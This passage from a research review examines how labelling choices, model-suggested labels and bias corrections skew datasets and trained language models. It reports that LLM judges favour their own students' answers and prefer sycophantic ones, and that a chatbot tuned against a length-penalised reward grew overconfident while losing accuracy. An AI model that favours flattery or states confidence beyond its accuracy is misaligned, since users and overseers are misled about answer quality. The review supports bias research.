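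Adding a profile slightly increased the similarity to every group of models that had only been pretrained. For models trained to follow instructions, which developers are more likely to use, the average effect was close to zero. Similarity to white people and men rose, while similarity to Black people, Asian people and women fell. The largest drop for a single characteristic was 0.074, in similarity to Black participants when models rated offensiveness as a Black person.

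The next table compares how far each group's average rating was from the overall average with how much the group's profile changed the instruction-following models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Profile | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: models' shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: models' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
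| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile shifts all of a model's ratings in a direction that isn't reliably tied to the group the profile names. The politeness results fit this conclusion well. Every profile raised the ratings, including the Asian one, even though Asian participants had given lower ratings than average. The Black profile raised them only slightly, although Black participants had given the highest ratings.

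The offensiveness results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The models lowered their ratings for the white profile and raised them most for the Black one, in line with the real differences between groups. But they exaggerated the difference for Black participants by about half, and they rated texts as considerably more offensive when answering as a woman, although women's real ratings were almost average. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the less those ratings resembled the group's own (correlation −0.93).

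The real differences are uncertain, because the offensiveness data came from only 251 people and Maurer and colleagues found that group differences in POPQUORN might not hold in the wider population.

Results for sexism labels also give little support to demographic prompting. Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama models profiles that combined gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The profiles often failed to bring the labels closer to people's, and sometimes made them worse. Asking a model to estimate what percentage of a group would object, as Amin and colleagues did, may work better than asking it to play a member of the group. But their study used different texts and mostly different models. It also found that people still did better than models in some tests of how one group differs from another.

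### People who check a model's suggestions

When a person reviews labels suggested by a language model, the suggestions can influence the reviewer and make the review a weaker safeguard. Reviewers may stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) or rely too much on a machine's answer (automation bias).

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 410 labellers to measure how a language model's suggestions affect people's labels. In the main experiment, people marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, either unaided or after seeing GPT-4's suggestions.

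| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority of people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Labellers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with suggestions.

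Some of this movement may have been improvement, since people with 20 themes to consider may have overlooked some until they saw the model's suggestions. There were no expert labels to check this against. Labellers with suggestions felt more confident, but did no better or worse on questions that checked their understanding. The suggestions did not save time, although the assisted groups had to answer one extra question about each excerpt.

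In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure. The researchers presented the figures as extracted by an AI, but had written them themselves so that they could control the errors.

Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. The extra step led people to reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% instead of 66%, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for people's characteristics and the time they spent. The extra work therefore moved the labels towards the machine's answers without making them less accurate overall. People in the hate speech experiments similarly favoured answers that finished the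 task sooner.

Reviewers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the guideline's definitions. Review of this kind would leave many conceptual errors in a dataset.

About half of the participants had reported their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without them.

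Automation bias can also spread social bias. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose candidates unaided, but followed a severely biased system's recommendations about 90% of the time.

Neither labelling study trained a model on the reviewed labels, so the effect on a finished classifier has to be inferred. Suppose a model suggests "toxic" for the phrase that a balanced pool flags 45% of the time, and 40% of labellers accept the suggestion without judging for themselves. The flag rate rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 67%, and a majority of three would flag the phrase 75% of the time instead of 43%. A classifier would probably learn this shift, because it is tied to a phrase in the classifier's input.

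### Passing preferences to another model

When one model is trained on another's output, it can pick up the other model's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model favours models trained on its output when judging answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models compare the trained models' answers.

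Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge prefers its own student in about 62% of contests and the other judge prefers it in only 38%. That was the average score when GPT-4o and Gemini had trained copies of Mistral 7B. The effect depended heavily on how the student had learned:

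| What the student received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Training with DPO on the teacher's rankings of answers | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

The middle row is the closest test of inheritance through preference labels. The effect there is small, averaging 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on another for a single pair of teachers. One likely reason is that a ranking conveys only a choice between two answers, while imitation passes on a teacher's wording and layout directly.

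Much of the favouritism came from such surface features. In a later test with GPT and Gemini models, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when it removed their formatting. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a BERT classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

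Favouritism also extended to related models. The score was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when they were the more distantly related GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Mixing in other training data reduced the score in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Their students may still have inherited preferences, because the score detects only those on which the two judges differ. If both teachers favoured the same style, both students could learn it and the score would not show it. Models from different companies share many errors, so a developer who replaces the judge with another company's model may still miss a skew that the student has inherited. A better test would compare the students'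 answers with the judgements of people who had not seen any model's suggestions.

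## Finding where a skew came from, and reducing it

A developer needs to find the source of a skew before choosing a remedy, because replacing the labellers will not remove a skew that came from the choice of texts or from pretraining. The table lists five research designs that can help. The first four are ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence that labelling caused a model's skew. The fifth is the most tightly controlled but covers a narrower question.

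| Research design | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Look for correlations in a finished dataset | Labels vary with some feature of the texts or labellers | Choice of texts, item difficulty |
| Compare models trained on different datasets | The datasets lead to different behaviour | Choice of texts, item difficulty, and pretraining if the base models differ |
| Have different groups label the same texts, then train a model on each set | The choice of labellers changes the model | Which difference between the groups matters |
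| Randomly assign labellers to versions of a task, then train a model on each set | The version of the task changes the model | Which part of the version matters |
| Edit one feature of a text and compare the model's responses | The model responds to that feature | Where it learned to, including pretraining |

The link between African American English (AAE) and the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset is a correlation of the first kind, and a keyword search could have produced part of it. The same problem affects comparisons between labellers. Cui and colleagues describe a check that compares one group's average label with the average for the whole dataset. If 60% of the texts sent to group A are insults, but only 30% of those sent to group B are, the groups' averages will differ by 30 percentage points even if their members would label every text identically.

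Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber's comparison of classifiers trained on five hate speech datasets is an example of the second design. The datasets differed in their texts and guidelines as well as their labellers. When the base models differ too, researchers can separate the effect of pretraining by swapping datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) took two pretrained models, trained each separately on both models' instruction data, and measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. Similar biases in models with the same instruction data would suggest that the data was the source, while similar biases in models with the same base would suggest pretraining. The paper concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning alters them. However, a swap changes the texts and their labels together, so it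 can't isolate the labellers' effect.

If different groups label the same texts, neither the choice of texts nor their average difficulty can explain differences between the groups' labels. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal (2022) had three pools of raters, formed by self-described identity, label the same comments, and trained models on each pool's labels. But the pools may also have differed in age, education or attitudes. Small pools can also differ by chance, because much label variation comes from individuals' reactions to particular texts, according to Maurer and colleagues. The design is weaker still if the groups judge partly different texts, as probably happened in Ali and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

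Random assignment makes groups of workers alike except for chance differences. *Annotation Sensitivity* randomly assigned workers to five screen layouts and trained a separate model on the labels from each. The dialect priming experiment also assigned workers at random, but nobody trained a classifier on the primed ratings.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used controlled edits to test what models respond to. Three commercial models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The test does not show whether the models acquired this preference from labellers or in pretraining. An edit can also change more than the feature it targets. In one example, adding jargon turned "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is harder to understand as well as more technical.

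If a dataset is too large to relabel, influence functions may help find the labels responsible. They estimate how much each training example changed a model's performance on a chosen set of test cases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested them on a reward model trained after some preference labels had been reversed to favour longer or more sycophantic answers. Influence functions found the altered labels better than any other method tested. But the test cases have to expose the particular bias, so a developer must already suspect what is wrong.

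### Guidelines and instruments

A project can prevent a skew before labelling starts by changing the guideline. In an experiment by Parmar and colleagues, students repeated a guideline's dominant pattern less often when they did not see its examples. But writers may need some examples to understand the task, so a project could instead vary the wording and structure of the examples, though the experiment did not test this.

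A project can test its labelling instrument by collecting labels for the same texts with several reasonable versions of it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets three times under each of twelve task designs. Median agreement was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa) when the design stayed the same and 0.76 (Cohen's kappa) when it changed. The models' labels varied more between these designs than people's labels did between five versions of a task.

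The study also reports design effects of 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. In survey statistics, a design effect is the factor by which the variance of an estimate exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size, so 3,000 tweets would measure the rate of hate speech only as precisely as about 27 would if the choice of model and design made no difference. Neither labelling more tweets with one version nor keeping only labels with high self-reported model confidence reveals this uncertainty. The study recommends comparing defensible designs and reporting the spread, which shows how much a result depends on the instrument but not which version is right.

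### Weighting a pool or drawing a panel

If a project already has labels from an unbalanced pool, it can weight them. Eckman and colleagues borrow the formula from survey research:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

In the pool that is 75% A, each label from group A gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 and each label from group B gets 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, because the public is half A and half B. The weighted flag rate for the disputed phrase is then 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.10, or 45%, which matches the public's rate.

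Their method, PAIR, applies the weights by copying labels from the under-represented group. In their simulation, it made the model's probabilities for offensive language about as accurate as those of a model trained on labels from a balanced pool, however much the two types of labeller differed. F1 hardly changed, because the imbalance had hardly affected it. For hate speech, PAIR did not clearly improve results on the full set of tweets, but it seemed to help on tweets where the original labellers had split fairly evenly.

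Weighting will probably work less well with real people than in the simulation, where group membership was the only systematic difference between labellers. Weights reduce a skew only if the characteristics used to set them are related to the labels. The project also needs reliable population figures and truthful answers from labellers about those characteristics. Weighting can't supply the views of a group with no members in the pool, and a large weight on a few people magnifies their random errors too.

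Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used sortition, the selection of people by lottery, as some governments do to form citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for a public dataset called PRISM, they drew a panel of 145 to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. Among the lotteries that met these quotas, they chose one that gave the person least likely to be picked the highest possible chance.

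They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the panel's preferences, on everyone's, and on everyone's weighted by each person's chance of selection. To compare the copies, they used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the copies' answers.

| Comparison | Share of contests won |
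|---|---|
| Panel against everyone, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Everyone, weighted, against everyone, unweighted | 52.0% |
| Panel against PRISM's own US-representative subset of 230 people | 57.6% |

Better representation may not explain most of the panel's advantage. The weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so both methods should produce similar gains. The advantage may instead come from the particular 145 people drawn or from repetition of their data. The panel supplied 5,737 preference pairs, compared with 57,750 from everyone, but each model received the same number of training updates, so each of the panel's pairs appeared about 20 times instead of twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened the panel model's training so that the models changed by similar amounts overall, the ranking stayed the same. A random panel of the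 same size would help to separate these explanations, but the main comparison did not include one.

Even the 2-point advantage of weighting is hard to interpret, because weighting also stopped people who contributed more comparisons from having more influence. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the United States, so the panel reflected the country's demographics better than the experience of living there. No human raters judged the finished models.

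### Individual labels and adjusted votes

Weighting and panel selection are possible only if a project has kept each person's labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish them, preferably anonymously, and let users decide how to combine them. Users could then also train a multi-labeller model. Some such models, including the one by Deng and colleagues, need only an identifier for each person and no demographic details.

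Ferrara and colleagues use individual preference labels to correct for bias during training. Their bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), from September 2026, requires the developer to name a trait, such as length, that should not earn extra credit. It assumes that each labeller sees an answer's score as

perceived score = quality + labeller's bias × trait

where the trait is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates quality and bias together. When a labeller who favours long answers picks the longer one, the vote has less effect on the chatbot than it would in ordinary DPO. When the same person picks the shorter one, it has more.

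With real labellers, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that ordinary DPO had added. In the smaller model, answers averaged 335 to 341 tokens instead of 385. There is no correct length to compare these with, so Ferrara and colleagues checked whether the model still relied on length to predict labellers' choices. The ordinary DPO model was about 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less. An older length correction, R-DPO, removed 77% of the added length but reversed the gap to −4 points, which suggests it taught the model to prefer short answers.

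Even if we know who cast each vote, we can't tell from the votes how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose one labeller favours long answers by 1.0 points on the reward scale and another by 0.4. Their votes would be the same whether those preferences were entirely bias, or long answers really were 0.4 points better and the biases were 0.6 and 0. We can learn the 0.6 difference between the labellers from the votes, but not whether the shared 0.4 is bias or quality. With β at 0.1, counting that 0.4 as quality would multiply the odds of a long answer by e^(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55.

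By default, the method's target is how common the trait was in the original model, so it includes any bias that model already had. A developer can set a different target, such as equal use of women's and men's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this "a normative decision" and say it should involve the people it affects.

BA-DPO works almost as well with a single bias estimate for the whole pool as with one for each labeller, so it doesn't require labellers' identities. Estimating each person's bias could still help a project spot strongly biased labellers, since the estimates correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the biases the researchers had planted. But the method corrects only the traits a developer names. When the researchers planted two biases and named one, the method left the other in place and removed only part of the named one.

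### When one correction causes another bias

Penalising one trait during training can push a chatbot towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model while deducting points for each token. With the largest deduction, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 56% to 41%.

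Tuning without the deduction left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the deduction must have caused both changes. Confidence probably rose partly because leaving out expressions of doubt saves words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Accuracy may have fallen because short answers leave less room for working something out. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

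Other corrections have had similar side effects. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests, R-DPO at its published strength cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share containing Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual training data reduced reward models' preference for vague answers but made their judgements of structure and sycophancy less like people's.

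Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what a chatbot writes after tuning, and the same reward model can affect two chatbots differently. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two chatbots and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy in the new answers. Developers could still miss a bias towards a trait they didn't measure.

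### What projects record

Two standard documents can record the information needed to trace a skew. A data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describes the language in a dataset, the people who produced it and the people who labelled it. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and others proposed the same year, contains answers to set questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) adds questions about how a project chose its labellers and what the work was like for them.

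In practice, much of this information is missing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared papers from before and after 2022, when computational linguistics conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their labelling. The table gives shares of labelling tasks, calculated from the study's counts.

| Detail in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether labellers received pay | 37% | 63% |
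| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| The guideline | 20% | 40% |
| Labellers' language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Any training of labellers | 13% | 21% |
| Labellers' gender | 1% | 8% |
| Labellers' age | 1% | 7% |
| Labellers' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Some of these gaps are harmless. A task with one labeller has no agreement to measure, and a labeller's age rarely matters for marking parts of speech. But papers on subjective topics such as hate speech did not report their methods more fully overall. Papers also gave less detail when people were judging a model's output than when they were creating a dataset, even though these judgements often support a paper's main claim.

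The checklist may not have caused the improvement, because reporting was already improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details from the papers. On a sample, its answers agreed only moderately with the researchers' checked answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), though about as well as two people agreed with each other. Reporting rates across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract.

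Without records of the labelling, nobody can trace a skew to it after the fact. A researcher who doesn't know who labelled which texts can't tell whether a group labelled strictly or received worse texts. Without the guideline and the screen layout, a researcher can't repeat the task with one change. Even weighting the labels requires knowing the make-up of the labeller pool. Sap and colleagues lacked such records, so they could not establish whether Perspective's labellers had caused the pattern in its scores.

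### The privacy cost

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that detailed records about labellers may make them identifiable even without names. The risk is greater when few people share a combination of age, race, education and location. Anyone who identified a labeller could learn that person's opinions on race or religion from hundreds of labels. Removing the demographic details may not protect labellers who also write text, because Chen and colleagues' classifier could usually recognise a writer from 50 short explanations.

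The risk of publishing individual labels depends on the project. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that the risk is usually low for medical data if the identifiers are random and the links to institutions and times are loose. Those labellers are mostly professionals who have consented, and their labels concern medical findings rather than their own politics. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating labellers' identifiers and estimates of their biases as personal data.

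Projects can also limit what they collect. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that more information about labellers is sometimes irrelevant to the task and could violate their privacy. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) suggests publishing summary statistics about the pool. These would show, for example, that 75% of labellers belong to group A, but not which labels they produced, so an outsider could not use the statistics to reweight the labels. A project could keep the records linking labels to labellers itself and let approved researchers use them under strict conditions.

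Breaking the link between labellers and their answers protects them better, but it also gives them less control. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets*, a project that could not trace answers to individuals had to tell its labellers that they could stop at any time but could not withdraw answers they had already given.
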